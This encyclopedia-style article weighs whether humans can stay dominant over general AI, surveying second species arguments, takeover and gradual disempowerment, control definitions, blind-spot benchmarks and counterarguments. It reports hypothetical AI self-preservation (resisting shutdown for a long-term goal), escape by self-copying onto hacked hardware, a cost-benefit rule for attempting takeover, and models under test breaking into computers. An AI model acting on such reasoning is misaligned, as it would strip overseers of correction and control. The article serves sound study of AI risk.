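# Whether humans can stay dominant over a general AI of human ability or more

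## What the claim says and what the words mean

Computer scientists, philosophers and economists debate whether people would still decide what happens on Earth once they had built artificial intelligence (AI) as able as themselves or more able. Here, a party is dominant if its wishes prevail when they conflict with those of any other kind of agent on Earth. Humans are dominant now. If a town wants a reservoir in a valley where beavers live, people decide the outcome, even when they choose to leave the valley to the beavers.

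A general AI is a system that matches people across nearly the whole range of cognitive work, unlike a chess program, which does so in only one field. Journalists and companies usually call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. A superintelligence is a general AI far more able than the best humans in nearly every field. In September 2026, the ABC News report *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* still treated general AI as something that models might achieve. It also described existing models acting without direction. Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed in July that models under test broke into other organisations' computers, though some observers noted that people had disabled some of the safeguards.

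The claim that a general AI would end human dominance has two versions. In the bolder version, an AI that merely matches human ability is enough, while the cautious version requires a superintelligence. Both draw on the second species argument, that humans rule other animals through superior ability and a more able AI would therefore rule humans. Taken literally, that argument supports only the cautious version, because a system that matches people is not more able than they are. The bolder version needs a further premise, which could be that AI systems would outnumber people. The philosopher Adam Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) that this might happen if phones, computers, televisions and cars all contain AI systems, and that military and economic systems would contain them too. A billion systems of ordinary human ability that never sleep and can coordinate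 might threaten human dominance, even though one would not.

Dominance is about conflicting wishes, so it matters whether an AI system has anything like wishes. A tool acts only as part of a person's task and has no aims that outlast it. An agent pursues a goal over many steps that it chooses itself. Bales describes two stock-trading systems near the two ends of this range. One has a minute to advise on whether to make a particular trade. The other tries to make as much money as it can, with no limit on when or how. Many systems fall in between, such as a program that decides for itself how to plan and book a journey and then stops. The same AI model can serve as a tool in one product and an agent in another, so "tool" and "agent" describe a system in use, not the model it runs on.

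### Control of a machine and control of the future

"Control" has two meanings in this debate. The first is people's ability to direct, correct, limit and switch off an AI system. A system disposed to let them do so shows deference, which the technical literature calls corrigibility. Most writers have this kind of control in mind. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects more than thirty definitions of the AI control problem and related terms, and nearly all of them concern the machine's behavior or goals. One of the few exceptions concerns whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" beside much more intelligent machines.

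Control of the future is people's ability to set goals for their own world and reliably reach them, whether or not they direct each machine. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole account on this second meaning. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. It defines a goal as a state of the world that someone desires, or a set of such states. The definition of control therefore excludes travelling faster than light, which nobody can plausibly attain, winning a lottery without cheating, which nobody can do reliably, and the sunrise, which will happen whatever people do.

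Chin and colleagues then set four conditions for being in control:

- **Setting and resetting goals.** A person who wants a job sets smaller goals, such as writing a CV and sending applications. After enough refusals the same person may apply elsewhere, or give up the search and take early retirement. Someone who could no longer revise a failed goal would have lost control even with every other ability intact.
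- **A working loop of sensing, deciding and acting.** A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, determines whether the room needs heat, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. (It does not set the target. A person does that.)
- **Enough capacity to meet disturbances**, a condition that comes from Ashby's law of requisite variety in cybernetics. A heater that copes with mild weather fails in a blizzard, and so does a strong heater whose owner has set it never to run at full power. A thermostat that took one reading a year would fail in any weather.
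- **Subsystems whose goals fit.** A delivery company does not steer its trucks. It sets routes and pays bonuses, so that what the drivers want serves what the company wants at the points where the two meet. Whether a driver also hopes to learn the guitar makes no difference.

Capacity and fit conflict. A driver with wide discretion can find a way round more closed roads, but can also stray further from what the company intended. Strict rules keep the driver closer to the company's intentions but reduce that flexibility. The trade-off would be hard with a general AI, because people would want it precisely for problems they cannot foresee well enough to write rules for.

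Chin and colleagues also express the idea as a function, f(g, s), of a goal g and a system s. A system is whatever someone uses to reach the goal, such as a machine, a workforce or a set of institutions. The value is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system has a high chance of reaching it, and "no" otherwise. People are in control of a goal g if they have some system s available for which f(g, s) = yes. They are in control without qualification if they only choose pairs of goal and system that give "yes". Control can therefore differ from goal to goal, so a society could keep control of its food supply while losing control of its courts.

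People can have either kind of control without the other. A shepherd with a dog controls where the flock goes without controlling each sheep, and people might likewise get the world they want from machines they do not individually direct. People can also lose control of the future without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts that receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can examine. Each program may still be doing exactly what its user asked.

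The definition is so broad that people can lose control under it without losing dominance. A blizzard that overwhelms a heater reduces people's control, but it has no wishes, so it does not dominate them. Dominance passes from humans only if another agent's wishes prevail over theirs. Chin and colleagues accept that people have been losing control in their sense for a long time, and that AI far below superintelligence can add to the loss, but this does not by itself support the bolder version of the claim.

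### How dominance could end

Bales distinguishes two senses of "power" in this debate. Power over people is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, and power to do things is the capacity for a wide range of actions. When one party holds illegitimate power over another, the other loses by definition. But one party's power to do things can benefit others too. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich, and the patients also gain. An argument that goes directly from "AI systems will become powerful" to "humans will lose power" therefore switches senses, and needs further steps to support its conclusion.

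Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss that people might suffer. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over humans. A good basketball coach also has power over the players, but with their consent and for their benefit, so the coach does not dominate them. Incapacitation means that AI systems undermine people's capacity to build a decent life, with food, shelter, friendships and some purpose. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

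Extinction would plausibly cause disenfranchisement, but none of the three requires extinction. An AI system could grow rich and direct human labour by paying wages, and it could remove people as a threat by keeping a few dangerous technologies from them, much as governments already do with their citizens. People might live comfortably under such an arrangement. Bales also imagines a mixed civilisation in which AI systems exert most of the control and, as a more remote possibility, one in which humans keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy and give people no say in it. In that last case humans might stay dominant on their own planet, though perhaps only because the AI systems cared somewhat about them or feared their weapons.

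People could also lose dominance without a revolt. Bales analyzes only takeover, in which AI systems gain power over people against their will. But his three forms describe what people lose. They could lose the same things through gradual disempowerment, in which work and decisions pass to AI step by step, perhaps with voters, owners and officials approving each step.

Greater AI ability does not raise the likelihood of all three outcomes at the same rate. An AI system has a reason to rule people only if it is strong enough to overpower them but still weak enough to have a use for their labour or be at risk from their interference. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone and says it may not exist, since any system able to rule humans might also be able to do without them. Incapacitation does not depend on this balance, because a system with goals of unlimited scope could take the resources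 people live on even if it had no use for the people. Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if its assumptions are granted. These include that some AI systems will have goals of this scope, that people will fail to control those goals, and that force will serve the systems better than trade. He finds the existing arguments for the assumptions speculative and considers the matter unsettled.

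### From Butler to Good

The claim is older than the electronic computer. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a half-joking letter by Samuel Butler, who later developed its ideas in the novel *Erewhon*. Butler asked what creature would succeed man in "the supremacy of the earth" and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected no uprising, and his letter is an early description of gradual disempowerment. Machines would gain supremacy as more people each day spent their lives tending them. People would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to people, and the machines would treat them kindly because they would depend on humans to feed them, repair them and produce their young. Butler ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was already impossible, human servitude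 had begun.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, took up Butler's idea in two radio talks. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), Turing argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, broadcast by the BBC in May 1951, he said that even if people could keep the machines under control, for instance by cutting their power at important moments, humans "should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Turing thus allowed that people might keep control of the machines and still lose standing.

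Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had less faith in the power switch. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common assumption, which many had used to dismiss Butler, that a machine must stay subject to the people who made it. He pointed out that programs that learned checkers could beat the person who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of practice. His main concern was speed. If a machine acts faster than people can follow, they may understand what it is doing only after the damage is done, and they "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because they cannot sense where their limbs are. In the terms of Chin and colleagues, the sensing part of the loop has failed, though people can still act.

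Wiener's argument does not require a machine cleverer than its makers, and he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. His argument therefore supports the bolder version of the claim, in addition to the argument from numbers. Wiener also saw the tension between capacity and fit, and compared it to slavery. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. He concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire.

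The classic source of the cautious version is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, on condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who quote this line often omit the condition, as Gizmodo noted, and the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depends on building the machine early.

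Good's reasoning also makes the two versions of the claim less different. A general AI that only matches people can design AI as well as they can, and if it can improve its own design, it may soon surpass them. How soon depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, which his definition does not specify.

All four writers picture the machine as an agent that pursues its own goals. Many critics reject that picture and see AI as a technology that people build, own and use as a tool. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend this view in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. If they are right, a more capable machine adds to the power of whoever uses it, and humans have no rival that could displace them.

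## The argument that greater ability brings dominance

AI systems would be a rival to people only if they were able to prevail over them and had some reason to try. The second species argument is mainly about the ability. AI Impacts, a research group, sets it out in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* and more fully in *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. In outline:

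1. When people and other animals need the same land for different purposes, people's wishes tend to prevail.
2. The main reason is that people are better at thinking and at coordinating with each other.
3. If another "species" appeared with abilities superior to people's, it would therefore come to dominate people in the same way.
4. AI will in effect be such a species.
5. So AI will dominate people.

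The prediction assumes that people dominate other animals because of their greater ability. If the reason is something else, a cleverer AI would not necessarily dominate people. Evidence from animals and from human conquests bears on this assumption. "Ability" is also too broad a word. AI Impacts points out that a calculator does sums better than any human but doesn't dominate anyone. The argument has to be about the particular abilities people use to gain and hold their position, such as planning, invention, persuasion and organisation.

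Calling an AI a "species" assumes that it has interests that can conflict with people's. Every animal species has such interests because it needs food and somewhere to live, but a piece of software may have no interests at all. Several writers have tried, in different ways, to explain why an AI would have them.

### What the main versions add

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the shortest version in the 2024 essay that opens his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. His only premise is that general AIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and he concludes, "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic" and uses it to prompt an intuition when he has only a sentence or two. He assumes the AIs' greater power, whereas AI Impacts derives it from greater ability. His conclusion is also much weaker than a prediction that people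 will lose. He notes that one difference from meeting aliens is that people get to build the AI.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the challenge of staying dominant over more intelligent machines the gorilla problem, because the fate of gorillas now depends on a more intelligent relative, humans. In his version of the argument, the conflict of interests comes from people's own instructions. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes a "standard model" of AI in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. People cannot state everything they care about, so the objective will leave something out. For instance, a system told to shorten a hospital's waiting list could do it by discouraging patients from joining. A very capable machine may also act in advance to prevent interference. Russell's argument therefore does not require a machine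 to become conscious and form its own aims. He does assume that designers will keep building machines with fixed objectives, though he thinks they could choose otherwise.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom adds the premise that a superintelligence would anticipate threats and plan around them better than humans do. This challenges the common belief that people could simply switch off a dangerous machine, a possibility Turing had raised. In a 2015 talk quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI expert Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals had not "flicked the off switch to humanity", though they had reasons to. He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary who can foresee such threats and plan around them.

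In the Oxford Martin School interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom also observed that even a system with no will and no ability to plan can be hard to switch off, and gave the internet as his example. People's dependence on a tool could therefore protect it from shutdown. The point about adversaries applies only to an agent that has some reason to stay on.

The fullest version is by Richard Ngo, in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), which also gave the argument its name. Ngo, an AI safety researcher, breaks it into four steps:

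1. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves.
2. These systems will be agents that pursue long-term, large-scale goals, because many kinds of training reward the pursuit of goals and because some goals will grow in scope when a system meets new situations.
3. The goals will conflict with what people want, because human wishes are complex and the tools for shaping an AI system's goals are inadequate.
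4. Such systems would gain control of humanity's future through superior intelligence, technology and coordination.

Ngo is most confident that much more intelligent systems will come and least confident that they will be agents with large goals. He judges each step assuming the earlier ones hold. The conclusion needs all four steps, so their probabilities multiply. If each step had an 80% chance given the ones before it, all four would have about a 41% chance of holding. At 50% a step, the figure would be about 6%. These numbers are only illustrations, and even a low probability would not mean that people stay dominant, since gradual disempowerment can happen without a takeover.

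### Why matching people might be enough

Ngo does not think greater ability brings power by itself. Scientific knowledge makes modern people far more capable than stone-age people, but he very much doubts that one modern person, sent back with only that knowledge, could take over the stone-age world. That person could be in only one place at a time, could not travel or send messages quickly, might die in an accident, and would have almost no infrastructure.

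Most of these limits don't apply to software. Training a modern AI system takes much more computing power than running it, so once a general AI exists, its owner can probably run many copies cheaply. Ngo expects that a superintelligence with internet access and goals that conflict with people's could make thousands more copies of itself by buying or hacking hardware. He writes that intuitions about what a single AI could do would then be out of date, and that "species" would describe the copies better.

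The same features might make up for a lack of superior intelligence, which would support the bolder version of the claim. David Jilk (2021), in *An Objective Laboratory Protocol for Evaluating Cognition of Non-Human Systems*, names three. People could copy a human-level system quickly and without loss, whereas each new human expert needs decades of upbringing and study. The system could connect directly to machines and sensors that people have to operate with their eyes and hands. It would also think faster whenever someone improved the computers it ran on. Jilk concludes that typical human ability with these three additions would be enough to make the system a threat, even without the creativity of an Einstein.

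Suppose that a company runs a million copies of a system that does desk work exactly as well as an ordinary worker, thinks ten times as fast and never rests. In a 168-hour week, each copy does 1,680 hours of human work, as much as 42 people working 40 hours each. The million copies therefore do the work of 42 million people. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, puts the Manhattan Project at a hundred thousand people for several years. On these assumptions, the copies could staff 420 such projects at once.

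The real figure would be lower. Running more copies and running them faster use the same chips, so an owner with a fixed stock of computers might have to choose between a million slower copies and a hundred thousand fast ones. Thinking is also only part of most work. If half the time in a drug project is spent thinking and half waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond, thinking ten times as fast cuts the total time to 55%, and no increase in speed could cut it below 50%. The copies would also share the original's mistakes, so they would be less likely to catch each other's errors than a million people, who make different ones.

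Lack of trust would also limit the copies. Grace argues that an employer who cannot check a system's values has a reason to prefer people or simpler tools, even if the system performs just as well. AI systems may also have no legal rights and earn no wages, in which case the proceeds of their work go to their owners. The 42 million would then make some humans much more powerful without weakening the dominance of humans over machines. Dominance depends on the labour that AI systems direct to ends of their own. If that were one hour in every thousand, the 42 million would amount to 42,000 workers. That is still a large organisation, but it would face governments, companies and all the AI labour that people still directed.

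A somewhat cleverer system also does not get the technology of a somewhat cleverer civilisation. Grace notes that John von Neumann, an exceptionally gifted mathematician, joined the Manhattan Project without making it quick. Large inventions take the effort of a society, so an AI that is a little better than one person should not be expected to outdo a hundred thousand people. This objection is strong against a single system but weaker against the million copies, which could match a workforce of that size if they organised themselves as well as people do.

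Grace also questions the comparison with unaided people. People will have AI tools, and a person with a good tool may do nearly as well as an agent with the same ability built in. In her example, someone who can multiply large numbers in their head has an advantage over someone with a calculator when choosing groceries, but hardly any when choosing a house, because fetching the calculator takes so little of the total time. She expects agents to keep a substantial lead in brief, fast tasks, such as responding to a rapidly changing strategic situation.

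### When events outpace human decisions

According to a separate argument, which AI Impacts calls "loss of control via speed", advances in AI would bring very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society. People need time to make choices that are better than random. If events moved fast enough, people could make almost no meaningful choices, and a future they did not choose would probably be bad for them.

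Wiener's warning about speed concerned a single machine, but this argument is about the pace of events as a whole, so it applies even if every AI system obeys its user. In the worked example, each copy can do almost five years of a full-time worker's work in the six weeks a parliament takes to debate a law. People might then lose control of the future without necessarily losing dominance, because they could have an off switch for every machine and still pass laws for a world that had already changed.

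AI Impacts replies that AI may not produce very rapid changes, and that AI could also help people take part faster. An assistant could summarise a bill for a legislator in seconds or collect the views of a million citizens in a day. The second reply works better for gathering information than for making decisions, because parties still have to bargain and voters still have to decide what they want.

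How fast events would move depends partly on whether AI systems improve their successors, the process that Good called an intelligence explosion. Ngo asks whether, if researchers raise an AI system's intelligence by some amount δ, the best successor it can design improves by more or less than δ. If each gain is half the size of the one before, the total never exceeds twice the first gain. If each is one and a half times the one before, ten gains add up to about 113 times the first. Ngo's comparison leaves out how long each step takes, so even an accelerating process could be slow at first.

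Ngo finds evidence on both sides. After a long period of development, game-playing systems such as AlphaGo went quickly from the level of a top amateur to beyond any human. Chess programs, by contrast, improved steadily over decades. Computing power grows fairly continuously, and with many researchers competing, an easy improvement that gives a sudden jump is unlikely to go unnoticed. He thinks progress will probably become much faster eventually than when he wrote, but is much less sure when. The loop might make little difference until AI systems are already superintelligent.

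The pace of AI progress also matters for a takeover. Ngo thinks taking over the world is very hard, partly because people in power usually act when they see their position eroding. They could do so more easily if AI took decades rather than weeks to pass from human level to superintelligence. A rapid change would make it more plausible that a single system could seize control through some new technology. With a slower change, many systems might gain influence inside companies and institutions, until people could no longer recover if those systems failed together.

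### Blind spots and final control

Jilk gives a different argument, in two parts, that the threshold lies at human ability and not above it. He says people must keep at least "final control" over any dangerous technology, meaning they must be able to stop it from spreading and to reach its power switch.

The first concerns systems that lack one of the major human faculties. Such a system cannot understand plans that depend on the missing faculty, so it cannot protect itself against them. Jilk expects humans, who are clever and devious, to find this blind spot and use it to keep final control.

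The other half concerns systems with no such gap. Humans are the only minds known to be able to escape this kind of control, and Jilk uses them as a model of what escape requires. A machine with all the major human faculties could eventually exist independently of humans. Since it could also copy itself, run faster and connect directly to other machines, it would probably outwit people. He limits the argument to minds that resemble human ones. Stranger systems might escape control despite large gaps in their abilities.

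Both halves are open to doubt. Prisoners have every human faculty, yet most stay in prison. Jilk's conclusion therefore depends heavily on copying, speed and connection, which would be of little use to an AI system on guarded computers with no outside connection. A blind spot would help people keep control only if they found it in time and it affected the system's ability to resist them. A burglar who cannot tell red from green, for example, is easier to keep out of a house only if the lock depends on colour. The system might also get round its weakness by asking a person or another program for help.

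Jilk proposed looking for such gaps with questions that are easy for people. Each question would be a page-sized image with a written answer. Ordinary people should score between 75% and 90% on average, and the system's designers must never have seen the question. An examiner would start with low confidence that the system matches people, perhaps 10% to 20%, then raise it moderately after each good result and cut it sharply after a bad one.

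Google researchers have since built something close to this, though for another purpose. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions, in 136 groups of four close variants of one task. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers put each question six times to each of 18 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and the models had no search or other tools.

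They measured the share of correct answers on a single try, which is the usual score, and the chance that a model gets all sixteen answers right when it answers each of the four questions in a group four times. The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try. On the stricter measure they averaged 85.8%, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest of the 18 models, a small and fast one, scored 68.7% on a single try and 18.6% on the stricter measure.

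Four people with pen and paper answered one question from each group, and 90.8% of their answers were right. The selection of questions favoured people in two ways. The researchers discarded any group if fewer than three of the four people had solved its first question, and they kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Even so, the best models did better than the people on a single try.

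Kelly and colleagues did not give people the stricter test, so human scores on it are unknown. As a rough estimate, suppose a person has a 90.8% chance of answering each question correctly, gives the same answer whenever a question is repeated, and makes errors independently across the four variants in a group. The chance of getting the whole group right is then 0.908⁴, or 68%. Real people might do better, because someone who understands one variant will usually understand the others. But the estimate gives no reason to assume that people are more reliable than the best models.

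The kind of mistake matters more to Jilk's argument than the number of mistakes. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in an image, or miscounted objects. More time to reason hardly helped with vision. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its score on the stricter measure rose by 3.1 percentage points for vision tasks, compared with 42.4 for mathematical and rule-following tasks. This looks like a real weakness in one faculty, because reasoning cannot supply details that the model failed to see in the image.

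But the models do not lack the ability. The eleven highest-ranked models solved every group on at least one attempt. Among the top twelve, most groups with any failures had them on only one of the four variants, and failing one variant did little to predict failing the others. The failures are scattered, and models from different companies share many of them. In one group of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, with 78 of 108 attempts failing. The other three variants together produced only 11 failed attempts.

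The gaps are larger on a harder test of vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 items, and eight models all failed the same 461 (16%) in each of three runs, before its makers added GPT-6 Astra to the comparison. The best score on reading text in images was 45.3%. The gap has largely closed on written questions. On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, the human score is 83.7%, based on nine people. Its website used to say that this beat every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but its makers have since struck out that statement.

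People could therefore still find images that defeat nearly all leading models, but it is less clear that this gives people final control. A model that miscounts a bunch of keys may still write software, move money and persuade people, and final control depends much more on those abilities. The gap is also narrowing quickly. On Kelly and colleagues' stricter measure, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%. A safeguard that relied on models' weakness at interpreting images might therefore stop working when the next model is released.

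If a party that lacks a blind spot can exploit one in its rival, as Jilk reasons, then machines could also exploit people's blind spots, a possibility he does not discuss. The people who took the exam questions did best on vision and worst on mathematics and reasoning, while the models showed the opposite order. On logical deduction, where people were least accurate, the models almost never failed. When one question asked about an event that had never happened, three of the four people answered with the name of a real treaty.

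None of this shows that current models have every major human faculty. The exam consists of single questions that take a person about a minute, so it cannot test whether a system can learn a job over several months, keep to a plan when circumstances change, or judge whom to trust. Jilk accepts that his own protocol could miss some kinds of long-term learning. By his argument, a serious gap in any of these abilities would help people stay in control of the machine more than its trouble with coffee mugs would.

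### Whether ability brings a wish to dominate

A system with no blind spots could still want nothing that brings it into conflict with people. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun base their objection on this point in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. In their view, intelligence does not supply the goal, and it no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. They argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because humans are primates, and intelligence was a key to social rank among their ancestors. Evolution gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so they do not need one, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

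Zador and LeCun suggest that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and they cite other intelligent animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Males of both species, however, fight over mates. Zador and LeCun expect people to turn AI into weapons, but they think even armies of superintelligent robots would remain under human command. LeCun has since compared future AI to a politician's staff, who are often smarter than their leader but do not want the job.

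The objection exposes the assumption hidden in the word "species". It does not answer Russell, whose machine has no drive to dominate and only carries out the objective that people gave it. The general form of his reply is that almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to gain means and avoid shutdown. Imagine an agent whose only goal is to keep a city's lights on for fifty years. It will fail if someone switches it off in the third year, and with more money, spare parts and influence it is more likely to succeed. It would therefore have a reason to resist shutdown without any instinct for survival. (Mathematicians have tried to prove when this holds.)

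The rejoinder is that this reply assumes such a goal. Grace observes that a chess player who cares only about winning the current timed game has no use for a plan to acquire resources and become a better player. People seldom plan a century ahead, so companies may have little reason to train AI systems that do. Grace also doubts that a useful system must weigh every action by its effect on a goal. A household robot might run on very many fixed responses, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could keep a house tidy for years without looking for new ways to do so, and so would never consider disabling its off switch.

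Even a system with a long-term goal would attempt a takeover only if it judged the attempt worthwhile. Grace says that world domination would, in principle, help her in her search for romance, but it would take so many resources and be so difficult that it is never the sensible next step. Suppose that a system can achieve a share v of its goal by permitted means. If it tries to seize power, it achieves the whole goal with probability p, and otherwise nothing. The attempt serves the goal better only if p is greater than v. A system that can get 90% of what it wants by ordinary work should not try unless its chance of success is above 90%. If the goal has no natural limit, such as making as much money as possible forever, permitted means might achieve only a millionth of it, and then any chance of success above one in a million would be enough.

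Greater ability raises the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds, but it may also let the system achieve more of its goal without one. The argument that a system would attempt takeover is thus strongest for agents with unlimited goals that people's rules severely restrict, and weak for a system that finishes a task and stops. A system like LeCun's loyal staff member would have a further reason not to try, since it would value its leader's decisions for their own sake. But Ngo and Russell both doubt that the methods they describe can reliably produce that disposition.

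Ngo partly agrees with the critics. He writes that human success came from a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as from intelligence, and that his own arguments about AI goals may rely too much on comparisons with people. He adds that nobody has a clear way to reason about general AI without some such comparison.

Grace restates the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals that differ from what people in general want, and a large company can do far more than any individual. The argument would then imply that corporations will take control of the future from humanity, yet most people regard them as a manageable problem. Anyone who accepts the argument for AI has to explain why corporations are different. Ngo answers that corporations consist of people, which puts pressure on them to respect human values. Employees can refuse an order, tell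 a journalist or resign, but a company staffed by AI systems would lack this check unless its designers had built them to do the same.

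## Evidence from other species and from human conquests

The comparison with other apes is the main evidence that people dominate other species through greater ability. A human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's. There are more than eight billion people and at most about 300,000 wild chimpanzees, and governments, farmers and logging companies decide how much forest the chimpanzees have left. *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, attributes human dominance to intelligence, particularly the collective intelligence of people working together, and adds that people and their livestock make up more than 96% of the weight of all mammals. Weight is a poor measure of power, though, since livestock outweigh people but don't decide how land is used.

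The mountain gorilla survives through human goodwill. Surveyors counted about 250 in the Virunga Mountains of central Africa in 1981, and 604 in 2015–16. Rangers remove snares and keep out poachers, vets treat injured animals, and tourists' fees pay for much of the work. The gorillas are much safer than they were, but they have no more control over what happens to them. If governments turned the forest into farmland, the gorillas could not stop them. A species can therefore lose all influence over its future and still do fairly well, as long as the dominant party wants it to.

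### Whether intelligence explains human dominance

People and chimpanzees are only one pair of species. AI Impacts notes that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but do not seem to dominate them. This is a weak test, because elephants and beetles rarely want the same thing. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an essay whose author admits to being no expert, offers a better test in chimpanzees and leopards. Leopards live in the same forests as chimpanzees and sometimes kill them, though they are less intelligent. The author knows of no general rule that the most intelligent animal in a place controls it, and suspects that humans differ in kind from all other animals.

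The timing of human success also suggests that brains are not the whole explanation. *Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old, but people with brains much like today's had no farms until about 12,000 years ago, and cities and writing came later. Human power was already growing before then, as hunter-gatherers spread to Australia and the Americas, but most of the increase since farming began cannot have come from better brains.

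The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives a rival explanation, cumulative culture, in his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). People copy skills from one another, improve them a little and pass them on, so a group comes to know far more than any member could work out alone. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but far better at learning a solution by watching someone else.

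Explorers have tested the idea by accident. The 129 men of John Franklin's expedition, which left Britain in 1845 to find a sea route through the Arctic, all died after ice trapped their ships, although Inuit families lived in the region. The men had ordinary human brains and the Royal Navy's best equipment. *Limits to Learning*, an essay that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, says that such explorers didn't know how to build igloos, hunt the local animals or make suitable clothing. Henrich also describes small, isolated societies that lost the ability to make complex things such as boats, although their members' brains had not changed.

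*Limits to Learning* goes too far in concluding that chimpanzees and humans differ little or not at all in individual intelligence. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have been surrounded by human culture but have never learned a human language, so a brain that can absorb culture is part of the explanation for human dominance. Carlsmith takes a more moderate position in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He finds the argument from human dominance suggestive, but notes that technology, culture and trade may explain much of what people credit to intelligence.

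Dominance may also be brief. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) accepts that humans dominate other species and that general intelligence gives them extraordinary power, but questions whether such intelligence is an advantage in the long run. A trait that helps a species in one environment can harm it in another. This doubt concerns only how long a dominant party lasts, so it offers little reassurance to those living under one.

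### What culture implies for AI

If culture made humans dominant, a general AI would need to be better than humans at acquiring and sharing knowledge to compete with them, but it would not need a better brain. Language models are trained on a large part of what humans have written. One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggests that the same program might have achieved very little in 1950, without the internet to learn from.

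AI systems can also pass on what they learn more easily than people can, because copying a system copies its skills. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that AI agents can transmit vast amounts of information quickly, and that programmers can rewrite and recombine their parts almost at will. Henrich's explanation weakens the second species argument as a claim about individual intelligence, but it also suggests that AI could overtake people by sharing what it learns more easily.

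*Limits to Learning* draws a more reassuring conclusion. New knowledge comes from trying things and failing, and a cleverer mind cannot skip this step. The program AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human experience of the board game Go within days because it could practise against itself as much as it needed. Nobody can practise taking over the world this way, so a first attempt would probably fail, and people would notice.

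This is a good reason to doubt that a newly built system could seize power all at once, but a weaker reason to expect people to stay dominant for decades. A takeover would largely involve ordinary activities, such as persuading people, running organisations and breaking into computers. AI systems in wide use would practise many of these every day and could share what they learned.

It may also matter whether the advantage comes from intelligence or something else. *How Smart Are Humans* argues that people have a better chance of checking AI systems' work or confining them if the systems are strong mainly because they are fast, numerous and well informed. A commenter replies that a group of such systems would still be far smarter than any group of people, so overseeing it would be just as hard. This reply is convincing where the systems work together, but if people can examine one copy at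 a time, the group's intelligence might not help that copy.

### Vinding's case against the chimpanzee analogy

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding argues that the gap between AI and people would not be like the gap between people and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have no symbolic language and no technology that each generation improves. Humans gained both, which Vinding calls a "zero-to-one" difference that cannot happen again. An AI could slightly improve predictions about the planets, but it could not repeat the step from having no physics to having physics. People could also use physics, economics and game theory to understand a superintelligence in general terms, while chimpanzees can hardly understand human politics.

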